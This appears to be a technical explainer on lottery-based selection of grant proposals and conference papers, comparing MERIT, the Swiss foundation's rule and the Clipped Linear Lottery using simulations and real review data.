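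With one grant, the funder is looking for the best proposal, which can only be 1 or 2. With two grants, it is looking for the best two, and proposal 1 is certain to be one of them because only proposal 2 could beat it. The other could be 2, 3 or 4, so proposal 2 now competes for the second grant with 3 and 4, which had no chance when there was only one.

No rule can avoid this and still maximise the guaranteed number, because the chances in the table are the only ones that do so, whether there is one grant or two. Similarly, some methods of dividing seats in a parliament can take a seat away from a state when the parliament grows.

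The Swiss rule gives the same chances as MERIT in this example if each proposal's estimate is the middle of its interval. Goldberg and colleagues also applied the Swiss rule to real proposals from the foundation's 2020 grant call, and raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524. The new figure would fit a draw for 11 grants among 21 proposals. The extra grant moved the funding line down one place, probably to a point inside many more intervals. Goldberg and colleagues report that MERIT also lowers some chances on these data when the budget grows, but they don't give figures.

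| Rule | Best worst case | Validity | Avoids maximum instability | Reversal symmetry | Monotonicity in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the k highest estimates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal draw above a threshold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swiss rule | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| MERIT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Choosing the k highest estimates satisfies every axiom, but it can't guarantee much when many intervals overlap. The results for the threshold draw assume that the funder sets the threshold at the k-th highest estimate. If the threshold were fixed in advance, an extra grant could only help the proposals in the draw, and changing one proposal could add only that proposal to the draw or remove only that proposal from it. The rule would then pass the tests for monotonicity and maximum instability.

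Goldberg and colleagues also offer a version of MERIT that satisfies monotonicity. It computes the proposals' chances for one grant, then for two grants with the constraint that no proposal's chance may fall, and so on up to k. In the example, proposal 2 keeps its chance of 1/2 when a second grant is added, and proposals 3 and 4 get 1/4 each. The guaranteed number of top-two proposals drops from 1.33 to 1.25. This version still satisfies the validity condition.

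### When the intervals are wrong

MERIT's guarantee covers only the rankings that the intervals allow. The table shows MERIT's results for the four proposals from the first section, which a generous and a harsh reviewer scored, with two grants to award and two kinds of interval. The second kind assumes a scale from 1 to 10.

| Proposal | True quality | Scores | Lowest to highest score | MERIT's chance | Missing scores filled in | MERIT's chance |
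|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 to 5 | 0 | 3 to 7.5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8, 4 | 4 to 8 | 1/2 | 6 to 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 7, 3.5 | 3.5 to 7 | 1/2 | 5.25 to 5.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 to 6 | 1 | 3.5 to 8 | 1/2 |

With the first kind of interval, proposal 4's interval lies entirely above proposal 1's, and every other pair overlaps. The best two could therefore be 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. The four proposals' chances add up to 2, so at least one of these pairs has chances totaling 1 or less, and the funder can't guarantee funding more than one of the best two on average. Giving every proposal a chance of 1/2 achieves that guarantee. But such a draw could fund proposal 1 and reject proposal 4, so the adjustment moves all of proposal 1's chance to proposal 4, which makes the best proposal certain to lose and the worst certain to win.

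Under the guarantee, the funder should fund at least one of the best two proposals on average. The best two are actually proposals 1 and 2, whose chances of funding add up to only 1/2. Choosing by raw mean would have funded one of them, and MERIT without the adjustment would have funded one on average.

The error occurs because proposals 1 and 4 have only one review each. A single score gives an interval of zero width, which MERIT treats as complete certainty. Adding reviews can widen an interval that runs from the lowest score to the highest but never narrow it, so this method tends to give the narrowest intervals to the proposals with the fewest reviews.

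Filling in the missing scores works much better here. With scores from both reviewers, proposals 1 and 4 would have averaged 7.5 and 4.5, which both lie inside the filled-in intervals. The only clear comparison now is that proposal 2 beats proposal 3, which is true. MERIT funds proposal 2 and tosses a coin between 1 and 4. The guarantee is again 1, and this time it holds, because the funder can expect to fund 1.5 of the best two.

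This method also ignores noise in the scores. Proposals 2 and 3 have no missing scores, so their intervals have zero width, and MERIT would treat their order as certain even if noise had reversed it. To be safe, a funder would need to allow for noise, missing votes and differences in scale together. But that would widen the intervals, so more proposals would overlap and MERIT would come closer to an equal draw among all the applicants.

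Intervals from a probability model have a similar problem. The Swiss foundation uses 50% intervals. If the uncertainty about each proposal's quality follows a normal distribution with the same spread, two proposals whose 50% intervals just fail to touch have about a 17% chance of being in the wrong order. With hundreds of proposals, at least one such pair will almost certainly be in the wrong order, which means the intervals rule out the true ranking.

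The guarantee weakens gradually. Each proposal's chance of funding is at most 1, so if the true best k differ from an allowed set by m proposals, the expected number of those k that are funded is at most m below the guarantee. A few wrong comparisons would do little harm in a call with 106 grants.

MERIT also cannot use a reviewer's direct comparison of two proposals when their intervals overlap. In the example, the two reviewers' rankings together gave the true order, but MERIT uses only the intervals, and the lowest-to-highest intervals put proposal 4 above proposal 1. Goldberg and colleagues suggest adding comparisons by the same reviewer as extra information, but the general version of the resulting problem is intractable, so it would need approximate methods.

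They also assume that every proposal costs the same. If the funder is willing to fund part of a request, it can treat a proposal that asks for three units of money as three identical proposals, but this may tempt applicants to misstate their costs. MERIT does not yet handle projects that need full funding or none.

Lotteries may also give reviewers new ways to influence the result. With intervals that run from the lowest score to the highest, a single very high score can keep a weak proposal in the draw, because few other intervals will lie entirely above its own. A single very low score can take away a strong proposal's guaranteed grant. Leaving out each reviewer in turn and averaging the remaining scores limits the effect. Scores of 4, 5 and 10 give an interval from 4.5 to 7.5 this way, instead of 4 to 10.

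## Mean scores, model rankings and lotteries compared on the same data

The raw mean, the model-based ranking, the Swiss lottery and MERIT rest on different assumptions, so Goldberg and colleagues ran the four rules on the same reviews. They first simulated reviews of proposals of known quality and counted how many of the best proposals each rule selected. They then took real reviews, where nobody knows the true quality, and calculated how badly each rule could do if the quality intervals were right.

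### Simulated reviews with known quality

One simulation resembles a grant call, with 350 proposals and 10 reviewers who score 80 proposals each. The other resembles a computer science conference, with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers who score five papers each. Reviewers get their proposals at random, and the scores follow the additive model of the earlier sections, with a shift for each reviewer and noise but no stretch. On a scale from 1 to 10, quality has a standard deviation of 2, the shifts 1 and the noise 0.5. The funder selects the top third, and Goldberg and colleagues repeated each simulation 50 times with these rules:

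- Raw mean: select the k proposals with the highest averages.
- Model ranking: fit the Swiss foundation's model to the scores and select the k proposals with the best expected ranks.
- Swiss lottery: take the same expected ranks with their 50% intervals, and draw lots among the proposals whose intervals contain the funding line.
- MERIT: take the same intervals, and set the odds to protect against the worst ranking they allow.

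The raw mean selected far fewer of the best proposals than the other three rules, which performed similarly. When the reviewers' shifts were larger, the raw mean got much worse, while the others stayed fairly accurate. The pattern was the same when selecting the top tenth instead of the top third.

Goldberg and colleagues plot the precision of the four rules on a scale from 80% to 95% without printing the values, but the gap can be estimated roughly from the design. At the simulated conference, a paper's raw mean has an error variance of (1 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.25, compared with a variance of 4 for quality. If all the distributions are normal and no score hits the end of the scale, the raw mean should find about 89% of the top third. The table gives the same calculation for other designs. The last column shows the result when every reviewer's shift is known exactly, which is about the most that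 correcting for shifts could achieve.

| Design | Reviews per proposal | Raw mean | Every shift known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grant call | 2 or 3 | 86% | 93% |
| Simulated conference | 5 | 89% | 95% |
| Simulated conference, shifts twice as large | 5 | 81% | 95% |
| Grant call where all 10 reviewers score everything | 10 | 97% | 97% |
| Conference with the NeurIPS 2014 variances | 5 | 80% | 82% |

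The raw mean does worst in the simulated grant call because 800 reviews spread over 350 proposals leave only two or three for each. If both of a proposal's reviewers are a point stricter than average, its mean drops by a point, which is half a standard deviation of quality. The model can correct for this because each reviewer scores 80 proposals, enough to estimate how strict they are.

Real Swiss panels, where most members score most proposals, are closer to the fourth row, so the simulation overstates how much the foundation would lose by using averages.

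The conference simulation exaggerates the loss too. Its shifts have four times the variance of the noise, whereas Cortes and Lawrence estimated that at NeurIPS 2014 the remainder had about five times the variance of the shifts. With their variances, even perfect knowledge of every reviewer's strictness would add less than two percentage points. The raw mean's performance depends heavily on how the simulated reviewers behave. It found only 40% of the top tenth in Tan and colleagues' simulation, where reviewers also stretched the scale, but about 83% in this one.

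### What the model contributes and what the lottery contributes

The model ranking, the Swiss lottery and MERIT all start from the output of one fitted model, so their lead over the raw mean comes from the model. The simulation gives no evidence that drawing lots improves a selection. It was unlikely to, since a funder with the right model doesn't need a lottery. More usefully, it shows that the two lotteries perform almost as well as the model ranking.

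The fitted model also has the advantage of matching the form of the process that generated the scores, which a real funder can't count on. To test a model that was wrong, Goldberg and colleagues gave each simulated reviewer a random stretch as well as a shift, but still fitted the model without stretch. All four rules got much worse as the stretches varied more. The raw mean was still the worst, and the other three still performed about equally.

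This simulation is a useful check on the ranking of the rules, but none of the four rules corrects for stretch, so it can't show how much a method that does, such as least square calibration, would recover. It is also the only one of these simulations in which the model is wrong. MERIT is meant for this situation but did no better than the other rules. One likely reason is that its intervals came from the wrong model. A simulation that built the intervals without any model, for example from each proposal's lowest score to its highest, would be a better test of MERIT's value to a funder that has no model it trusts.

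### Worst-case scores on real reviews

For the real reviews, Goldberg and colleagues scored each rule by the expected share of the best k proposals that it selects under the least favourable ranking the intervals allow, which is the quantity MERIT maximises.

The comparison uses three sets of reviews. The Swiss set covers the 2020 project call, which had 353 proposals and 106 grants. The NeurIPS 2024 set has 4,035 accepted papers, with talk slots for about a tenth of them. The ICLR 2025 set has 11,520 submissions, of which the conference could accept about 32%.

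For the Swiss proposals, they used the 50% intervals from the foundation's model. They also made a second set by filling in the missing votes, with the panel's median in place of its average. Conferences have no standard method, so they built intervals for the papers in three ways:

- Leave one out: the range of a paper's averages after removing each reviewer in turn.
- Noise model: a 50% interval from a model in which each paper has its own quality and its own amount of noise. It has no term for reviewers' strictness.
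- Criteria: the range between a paper's original score and the score it would get if every reviewer weighed soundness, presentation and contribution by one common formula.

MERIT did better than the other rules. Its lead over the Swiss rule was largest for NeurIPS with the criteria intervals, at 0.19, compared with about 0.14 for NeurIPS with the noise model and 0.11 for ICLR with the criteria intervals. With nearly 400 talks to give, a lead of 0.19 means selecting about 75 more of the best papers in the worst case.

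Selecting the top k outright did badly on NeurIPS papers when the intervals were wide, because an adversary could then rank many of the selected papers below the rejected ones. The Swiss rule did little better on the noise-model and criteria intervals for NeurIPS. It gives a paper whose interval ends just below the funding line no chance of selection, even though that interval may overlap those of several accepted papers and the rejected paper may be better than they are. MERIT gives many such papers some chance.

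### How many proposals enter the lottery

The table shows the percentage of all proposals that each rule accepts outright, the percentage it puts in the lottery, and the chance of success for those in the lottery.

| Reviews and intervals | Swiss rule: outright | Swiss rule: lottery | Swiss rule: chance | MERIT: outright | MERIT: lottery | MERIT: chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, model | 28.0 | 3.7 | 54% | 28.3 | 3.4 | 50% |
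| Swiss, missing votes filled in | 5.4 | 26.9 | 92% | 5.4 | 26.9 | 75–94% |
| NeurIPS, leave one out | 3.4 | 17.9 | 34% | 3.4 | 16.5 | 36–94% |
| NeurIPS, noise model | 4.0 | 27.5 | 20% | 2.2 | 25.7 | 16–83% |
| NeurIPS, criteria | 1.6 | 10.4 | 78% | 4.5 | 18.7 | 14–45% |
| ICLR, leave one out | 22.0 | 22.8 | 44% | 11.1 | 32.4 | 51–88% |
| ICLR, noise model | 21.2 | 27.7 | 40% | 9.5 | 34.4 | 45–87% |
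| ICLR, criteria | 16.2 | 25.2 | 63% | 17.6 | 24.3 | 50–88% |

With the Swiss model's intervals, the two rules give almost identical results. MERIT draws lots among 12 proposals for six grants, and the Swiss rule among 13 for seven. The choice of intervals matters far more here than the choice of rule. When the intervals come from filling in the missing votes instead, both rules put 95 proposals in a lottery for 87 grants, so most of them would still win. The lottery is probably this large because the median of a few whole-number votes takes few distinct values, which leaves large groups of proposals tied.

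Both lotteries would be very large at a conference like ICLR. With the leave-one-out intervals, MERIT would accept about 1,300 papers outright and draw lots among 3,700 others. The Swiss rule would accept about 2,500 outright and draw lots among 2,600. MERIT has the better worst-case score, but it accepts about half as many papers outright, which authors of strong papers might resent.

For NeurIPS papers with the noise model, MERIT's lottery gives papers chances of selection from 16% to 83%, with higher chances for those that have more papers below them and fewer above. The Swiss rule gives every paper in its lottery a 20% chance. Goldberg and colleagues note that a single funding line may be easier to explain to applicants than MERIT's varying chances.

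### Missing reviews

Goldberg and colleagues also removed votes at random from the Swiss data, filled in the gaps in the same way, and recalculated the worst case, repeating this 50 times. All the rules did worse as more votes went missing. With 15% to 25% missing, the Swiss lottery had no advantage over selecting the top k outright. With 40% missing, selecting the top k outright scored close to zero.

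MERIT was ahead at every level, but this doesn't mean it could still identify good proposals. Once every interval overlaps every other, MERIT becomes an equal lottery among all 353 proposals, which a funder could run without reviewing them.

### What a worst-case score can show

MERIT is defined as the rule that maximises this worst-case score, so it could not have scored lower than the Swiss rule, and only the size of its lead is informative. The lead of 0.19 shows that the Swiss rule gives a funder with those intervals a much lower worst-case score than necessary. The near tie on the Swiss model's intervals suggests that the Swiss foundation would gain little by switching to MERIT.

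The score also depends on the intervals being correct, but none of the three kinds of conference interval allows for a reviewer's strictness. The worst ranking these intervals allow may therefore be much better for the funder than the worst plausible ranking. A worst-case lead of 0.19 doesn't mean that MERIT would select 19 percentage points more of the best papers in practice. In the simulations where quality was known, MERIT had no clear lead over the Swiss rule.

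The result can differ when the aim is something else, such as stability. In the 2026 tests by Goldberg and colleagues, MERIT was steadier than the Swiss rule when they selected a tenth of the proposals, but not always when they selected more. When they selected a third of the NeurIPS papers, a one-step change to a single score could move one paper's chance of selection by 0.85 under MERIT and 0.59 under the Swiss rule. When they selected a third of the ICLR papers, MERIT was steadier, with changes of at most 0.001, compared with 0.63 under the Swiss rule.

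### An independent simulation of funding lotteries

Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, compared the lotteries that funders run by how much each one leaves to chance. They sort the procedures into five types:

| Procedure | What chance decides | Funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel ranking | Nothing; the panel reassesses ties | Most funders |
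| Tie-breaking lottery | Which of the proposals tied at the funding line win | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |
| Lottery with bypass | A set share of the grants, after the panel funds its favourites | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund |
| Lottery of fundable proposals | All the grants, among proposals the panel considers good enough | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
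| Full lottery | All the grants, among all applicants | None |

Their simulated calls have 100 proposals. Each proposal has a reference evaluation, which is the judgement that the same panel would reach with unlimited time and knowledge. The panel's actual evaluation is

evaluation = reference evaluation + random error + bias

where the bias depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's gender. The model then rounds the evaluation to a grade. In the main setting, a panel of five reviewers with a five-point scale has 21 possible grades, and the funder can pay for half the proposals.

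Feliciani and colleagues scored each procedure on three measures. *Epistemic correctness* is the correlation between the funding decisions and the reference evaluations. *Unbiased fairness* is high when the decisions don't depend on the biasing trait. *Distributive fairness* is high when grants go to many different proposals over repeated runs of the same call. They generated 100 sets of proposals for each combination of settings and ran every procedure 100 times on each set.

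In the main setting, procedures that left more to chance were less correct but fairer on both measures. The tie-breaking lottery nearly matched the panel ranking on correctness and bias, and spread the grants only slightly more evenly. The lottery with bypass behaved much like a panel when it awarded 10% of grants by lot, and much like a full lottery at 90%. Feliciani and colleagues found no literature that justifies or evaluates the share of grants that funders choose to award by lot.

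Under stronger competition, with a quarter of the proposals funded and a higher minimum grade, the tie-breaking lottery instead spread grants more evenly than either the panel ranking or the lottery with a 10% share. Feliciani and colleagues suggest this may be because its pool of tied proposals is larger than the other lottery's pool. Given their settings, though, the difference may come from the number of grants each lottery decides. By their formula, about 30 of the 100 proposals would get the top grade, so the tie-break would decide all 25 grants, while the lottery with a 10% share would decide only two or three. With half the proposals funded, about 12 would tie for the last seven grants. The number of grants a tie-breaking lottery decides therefore depends on how finely the panel grades and where the funding line falls.

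In simulations by both Goldberg and colleagues and Feliciani and colleagues, a small lottery around the funding line selects about as well as no lottery. The simulations are built differently, which makes their agreement more informative. Feliciani and colleagues' panel gives each proposal one grade, so there are no individual reviewer shifts and no model to correct them. Their study therefore isolates the effect of the lottery, but it can't show what calibration adds. It also doesn't cover MERIT, since every proposal in a lottery has the same chance.

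Feliciani and colleagues also simulate bias, which Goldberg and colleagues' simulations leave out. In the simulation, the tie-breaking lottery barely reduced the influence of the biasing trait on who got funded, because the panel's biased grades had already decided most of the outcomes. The Swiss foundation argues that drawing lots rules out bias, but a tie-breaking lottery removes only the bias that would have entered when the panel reassessed the ties. Reducing bias substantially required awarding many more grants by lot, which meant choosing fewer of the proposals that the panel would have favoured under ideal conditions.

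Feliciani and colleagues therefore ask why a funder would adopt a controversial tie-breaking lottery if it is about as fair as a panel. They suggest basing the decision on other factors, such as costs and public acceptance. Neither their simulation nor the four-rule comparison measures these.

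## Limiting how much one score can matter: the Clipped Linear Lottery

Funders use lotteries partly so that a few hundredths of a point don't decide who gets the last grant. Under the Swiss rule and MERIT, such small differences can still decide it, because both rules sort proposals into groups with different chances of funding, and changing one score can move a proposal to another group. In 2026, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah measured how much a single score can change a proposal's chance and proposed the *Clipped Linear Lottery*, which limits that change.

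### One changed score in existing lotteries

Earlier sections gave some of the largest changes in a single proposal's chance of selection when one review score changed by one point. The table adds the total change across all proposals, counting increases and decreases alike. These totals are calculated from the sensitivity figures in the 2026 paper. For both conferences, the task was to choose which accepted papers get a talk, and the ICLR rows cover only the 3,710 accepted papers.

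| Data | Share selected | MERIT: largest change in one chance | MERIT: total change | Swiss rule: largest change in one chance | Swiss rule: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10% | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS | 10% | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Swiss | 10% | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| ICLR | 50% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS | 50% | 0.54 | 206 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Swiss | 50% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 4.3 |

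The total change matters because a rule can change many papers' chances of selection by a small amount each. When MERIT selected a third of the ICLR papers, each paper's chance changed by no more than 0.001, but the changes added up to 0.6, so hundreds of papers must have been affected. In the most extreme case, with half of the NeurIPS papers selected, changing one reviewer's score by one point shifted about 103 of the 2,017 places from some papers to others. Many NeurIPS papers probably have identical intervals, so changing one interval can alter its comparisons with hundreds of others.

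These are the worst changes in each dataset, and a typical change may have no effect. The intervals in the tests all came from leaving out one reviewer at a time, but the Swiss foundation uses its model's intervals, so the 0.92 doesn't apply to its actual lotteries.

Reviewers often change individual scores. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of their ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5%, among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision. When one review was at least two points below all the others, ICLR accepted 53% of papers if the low reviewer raised the score and 19% if not. The higher score may not have caused the acceptance, because a good reply from the authors could explain both, and the records don't show whether scores changed before or after the decision.

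### What smoothness means

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah call a selection rule *smooth* if, for any two tables of scores for the same proposals,

total change in all the chances ≤ L × total change in all the scores

Both totals count increases and decreases as positive amounts. A smaller L means a steadier rule. The scores run from 0 to 1, so one point on a scale from 1 to 10 counts as 1/9 and can change the chances by at most L/9 in total. Because the chances always add up to k, the increases equal the decreases, and no proposal's chance can change by more than half the total. One point can therefore raise or lower a proposal's chance by at most L/18.

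Selecting the k highest means is not smooth for any L, because a tiny change in scores can swap the proposals ranked k and k+1, which changes the selection probabilities by 2 in total. The Swiss rule has the same problem at the edges of its lottery group, and MERIT is guaranteed to avoid only the most extreme jumps.

The effect of L also depends on how many levels the scale has. On ICLR 2027's four-level scale, one step is a third of the range, so the same L permits three times as large a change per step as on a ten-level scale. Coarse scales also cause ties. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, 17% of papers were above the acceptance line and 21% had a mean score exactly on it. With 32% accepted and ties broken at random, a tied paper has about a 71% chance of acceptance. Changing one review by one step moves that chance to 0% or 100%, depending on the direction.

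### The rule

The Clipped Linear Lottery replaces the groups with a straight line:

1. Compute a quality estimate for each proposal from 0 to 1, such as its mean score.
2. Multiply every estimate by the same slope, w.
3. Add the same constant, b, to all the results. Treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1, and choose b so that the chances add up to k.
4. Draw k winners with these chances, for example by systematic sampling, as for MERIT.

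A suitable b always exists because the sum of the chances goes continuously from 0 to n as b increases from a very low value to a very high one.

Suppose a funder has two grants for four proposals and uses a slope of 3. The constant is then −1.

| Proposal | Estimate | Estimate × 3 | After subtracting 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
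| D | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 |

The funder funds D, rejects A, and gives the other grant to C with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. If B's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the constant becomes −1.15, and the chances of B and C become 0.35 and 0.65. At a slope of 3, the higher estimate alone would add 0.3 to B's chance, but the lower constant cancels half of that.

A change in one score moves one estimate, and the slope w multiplies that movement. The constant then shifts to keep the total of the chances at k, which changes the other chances by at most the same amount. If the estimates can move by at most D in total per unit of change in a score, the chances can change by at most 2 × w × D in total per unit, so setting w = L / (2D) guarantees smoothness L. With r reviews per proposal and the mean as the estimate, D = 1/r, so w = L × r / 2. If some proposals have fewer reviews than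 others, r is the smallest number of reviews.

Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, had already studied the same kind of rule with a slope of 1. In one of their examples, four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 compete for two places and get chances of 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925. If the first score rises to 0.3, that candidate's chance rises by 0.15 and the other three each fall by 0.05. The total change is 0.3, which is below the limit of twice the change in the score, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With more candidates, the total can come closer to the limit. In tests with 1,000 candidates, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah found cases within 1% of it, so the limit could not be much lower.

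Unlike MERIT, this rule never lowers a proposal's chance when the funder adds a grant, because an extra grant can only raise the constant. With three grants in the example, the chances become 0.05, 0.95, 1 and 1. A smaller slope never reduces the number of proposals in the lottery, so a funder that wants at most, say, 50 can look for the smallest slope that stays within that limit.

### The price of a gentle slope

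The slope w determines how far apart two proposals' mean scores must be for one to be certain of success and the other to have no chance. On the 0-to-1 scale, that distance is 1/w. In points, it is 1/(nd), where n is the number of reviews and d is the largest change in chance that the funder will accept from one point in one review.

| Largest change allowed from one point | Distance with three reviews | Distance with nine reviews |
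|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.10 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.05 | 6.7 points | 2.2 points |

Mean scores at ICLR and NeurIPS cluster between about 5.5 and 6.4 on the ten-point scale. With three reviews per paper and a limit of 0.10, almost every paper would enter the draw, and a paper averaging 6.4 would have only about a 0.27 higher chance of acceptance than one averaging 5.5. A grant panel of nine reviewers can get the same protection with a much smaller lottery.

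Goldberg, Fanti and Shah measure the cost as *regret*: the sum of the k highest estimates, minus the expected sum for the proposals that the lottery selects. For mean scores, they prove that the Clipped Linear Lottery's regret is never more than

k × (1 − k/n) / (2 × L × r)

An equal draw among all applicants has a worst-case regret of k × (1 − k/n), so the bound is that figure divided by 2Lr. The paper describes an L of at least 1/r as especially natural, because a one-unit change in one score moves the mean by 1/r. But an L of exactly 1/r gives a slope of only 1/2. Suppose a funder has ten grants for 100 proposals, and every reviewer gives ten proposals top marks and the other 90 the lowest marks. At that slope, each of the ten has a 55% chance of funding and each of the rest has a 5% chance. The funder would pick 5.5 of the ten on average, a regret of 4.5, which equals the bound. Few funders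 would accept that, and a slope of 1, or an L of 2/r, would be enough to fund all ten outright.

No other smooth rule can do much better in the worst case. The proof starts from a table in which every proposal has only zeros. Since the chances add up to k, the k proposals with the lowest chances have at most k²/n between them. Now raise all the scores of those k proposals by some amount d, which makes them the best. Smoothness limits the total change in chances to L × k × r × d, and at most half of that can go to these proposals. They must therefore still miss many of the places. Choosing the d that does the most damage shows that every rule with smoothness L has a worst-case regret of at least

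k × (1 − k/n)² / (2 × L × r)

provided L is at least (1 − k/n) / r. In the example with ten grants, this is 4.05, compared with 4.5 for the Clipped Linear Lottery.

The two formulas differ by a factor of 1 − k/n, which depends only on the acceptance rate. When 10% of proposals succeed, the rule's bound is 11% above the minimum, and when half succeed it is twice the minimum. Nobody has yet shown whether a better rule or a sharper proof could close this gap.

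For smaller values of L, the minimum regret is k × (1 − k/n − L × r / 2), which approaches the regret of an equal draw as L goes to 0. At L = 0, changing the scores cannot change any proposal's chance of selection, so the rule has to ignore the reviews.

### Alternatives and experiments

Bairaktari and colleagues justify the straight line as a matter of fairness. They require that two candidates' chances differ by no more than their scores do, and prove that shifting all the scores by one constant and cutting off the results at 0 and 1 gives the highest expected total score under that condition. Smoothness is a different requirement, which limits how much the chances change when the scores change. For example, a rule that always picks the first k names on the list is perfectly smooth, because changing the scores never changes anyone's chances, but it is unfair to candidates lower on the list.

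*Softmax* sampling, which is common in machine learning, draws winning proposals one at a time, with chances that grow exponentially with the proposals' estimates. It can also reach any desired smoothness, but its regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of proposals. With 353 proposals and 10% selected, that bound is nearly ten times the one for the Clipped Linear Lottery. Softmax also gives even the weakest proposal some chance.

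*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. The standard version sets the same limit for a tiny change in a score as for a large one, so a private rule's selection probabilities can still jump at a threshold. A version that scales the limit with the size of the change guarantees smoothness, but relying on that guarantee raises the minimum regret by a factor of about k × log(n/k).

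In experiments on the three real datasets and one with 200 synthetic proposals, the Clipped Linear Lottery had lower regret than softmax at every level of smoothness tested, though its lead was smaller at higher acceptance rates. The 2026 paper says that regret is higher when scores bunch near the acceptance line, but in its test with synthetic scores, regret fell as the scores bunched more closely, because picking a slightly lower-scoring proposal then adds little regret.

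The new rule was also much smoother than MERIT and the Swiss rule at the same regret. The comparison is stricter on the new rule in one respect, because its smoothness figure covers every possible change to the scores, while the older rules' figures cover only one-point changes in one dataset. But regret is measured in mean scores, which the new rule maximises as far as smoothness permits, and it doesn't reflect MERIT's worst-case guarantee.

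### Strict reviewers still do harm

The guarantees hold for every table of scores and assume nothing about reviewers, but they concern the scores, not the quality of the proposals, so the lottery does not correct miscalibration. The four proposals from the first section had true qualities of 8, 6, 5 and 4 but raw mean scores of 5, 6, 5.25 and 6. On a ten-point scale with two grants and a slope of 3, the lottery gives them chances of 0.31, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.65. The best proposal has about half the chance of the worst, and the expected number of the best two that get funded is 0.96, slightly below the 1 expected from an equal draw. The regret measure is based on the scores, so it would treat proposals 2 and 4 as the ideal choice.

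A funder could calibrate the scores first and use the results as estimates. The guarantee then depends on D, which calibration usually increases because changing one score also changes the estimate of that reviewer's strictness. Suppose every reviewer reads five papers and the funder subtracts each reviewer's mean. Raising one score by a point raises the reviewer's mean by 0.2, so that paper's adjusted score rises by 0.8 and the other four fall by 0.2 each. The total change is 1.6 points instead of 1, so the funder has to cut the slope by more than a third to keep the same L.

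The cautious NeurIPS correction reacts less. With the 2014 variances held fixed, and four papers that nobody else has read, the total is about 1.13. Dividing by each reviewer's standard deviation puts no limit on the effect of one score, because the divisor can be almost zero when a reviewer gives nearly equal scores. Least square calibration can also react sharply. In the earlier example with only two shared proposals, raising one of reviewer B's scores from 3.5 to 3.8 moved proposal 1's estimate from 10 to 13, ten times the change in the score. A funder can still run the lottery on the output of such a model, but the guarantee about single scores may be too weak to be useful.

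### When to prefer MERIT

The Clipped Linear Lottery treats the distance between scores as meaningful. Among proposals in the draw, a two-point lead raises the chance of selection twice as much as a one-point lead. A funder that shares Goldberg and colleagues' doubts about what a point means has a reason to prefer MERIT, which ignores these distances.

If the intervals are narrow, the Clipped Linear Lottery can also break MERIT's validity condition by funding a proposal over a clearly better one. In the table with proposals A to D, B wins a grant one time in five, and whenever it does, C loses, even if the funder is certain that C is better.

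Goldberg, Fanti and Shah advise funders to choose whether stability or clear comparisons matter more to them, and describe a way to guarantee each. A funder that puts stability first can require stronger evidence before calling one proposal clearly better, by widening every interval to at least 1/(2w) on each side of the estimate. Two intervals are then separate only if the estimates differ by more than 1/w, and in that case the better proposal is certain to win or the worse one is certain to lose. At a slope of 3 on a ten-point scale, each interval must extend at least 1.5 points on each side. A funder that puts clear comparisons first can keep its intervals and replace the lottery's chances with the closest ones that make the better proposal certain to win or the worse one certain to lose whenever two intervals are separate, but it may lose the stability guarantee.

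Neither paper tests how people respond. Reviewers might argue less near the funding line if one point could only slightly change a proposal's chance of funding, and applicants might find the gradual version fairer, but Goldberg, Fanti and Shah leave both questions to future trials.
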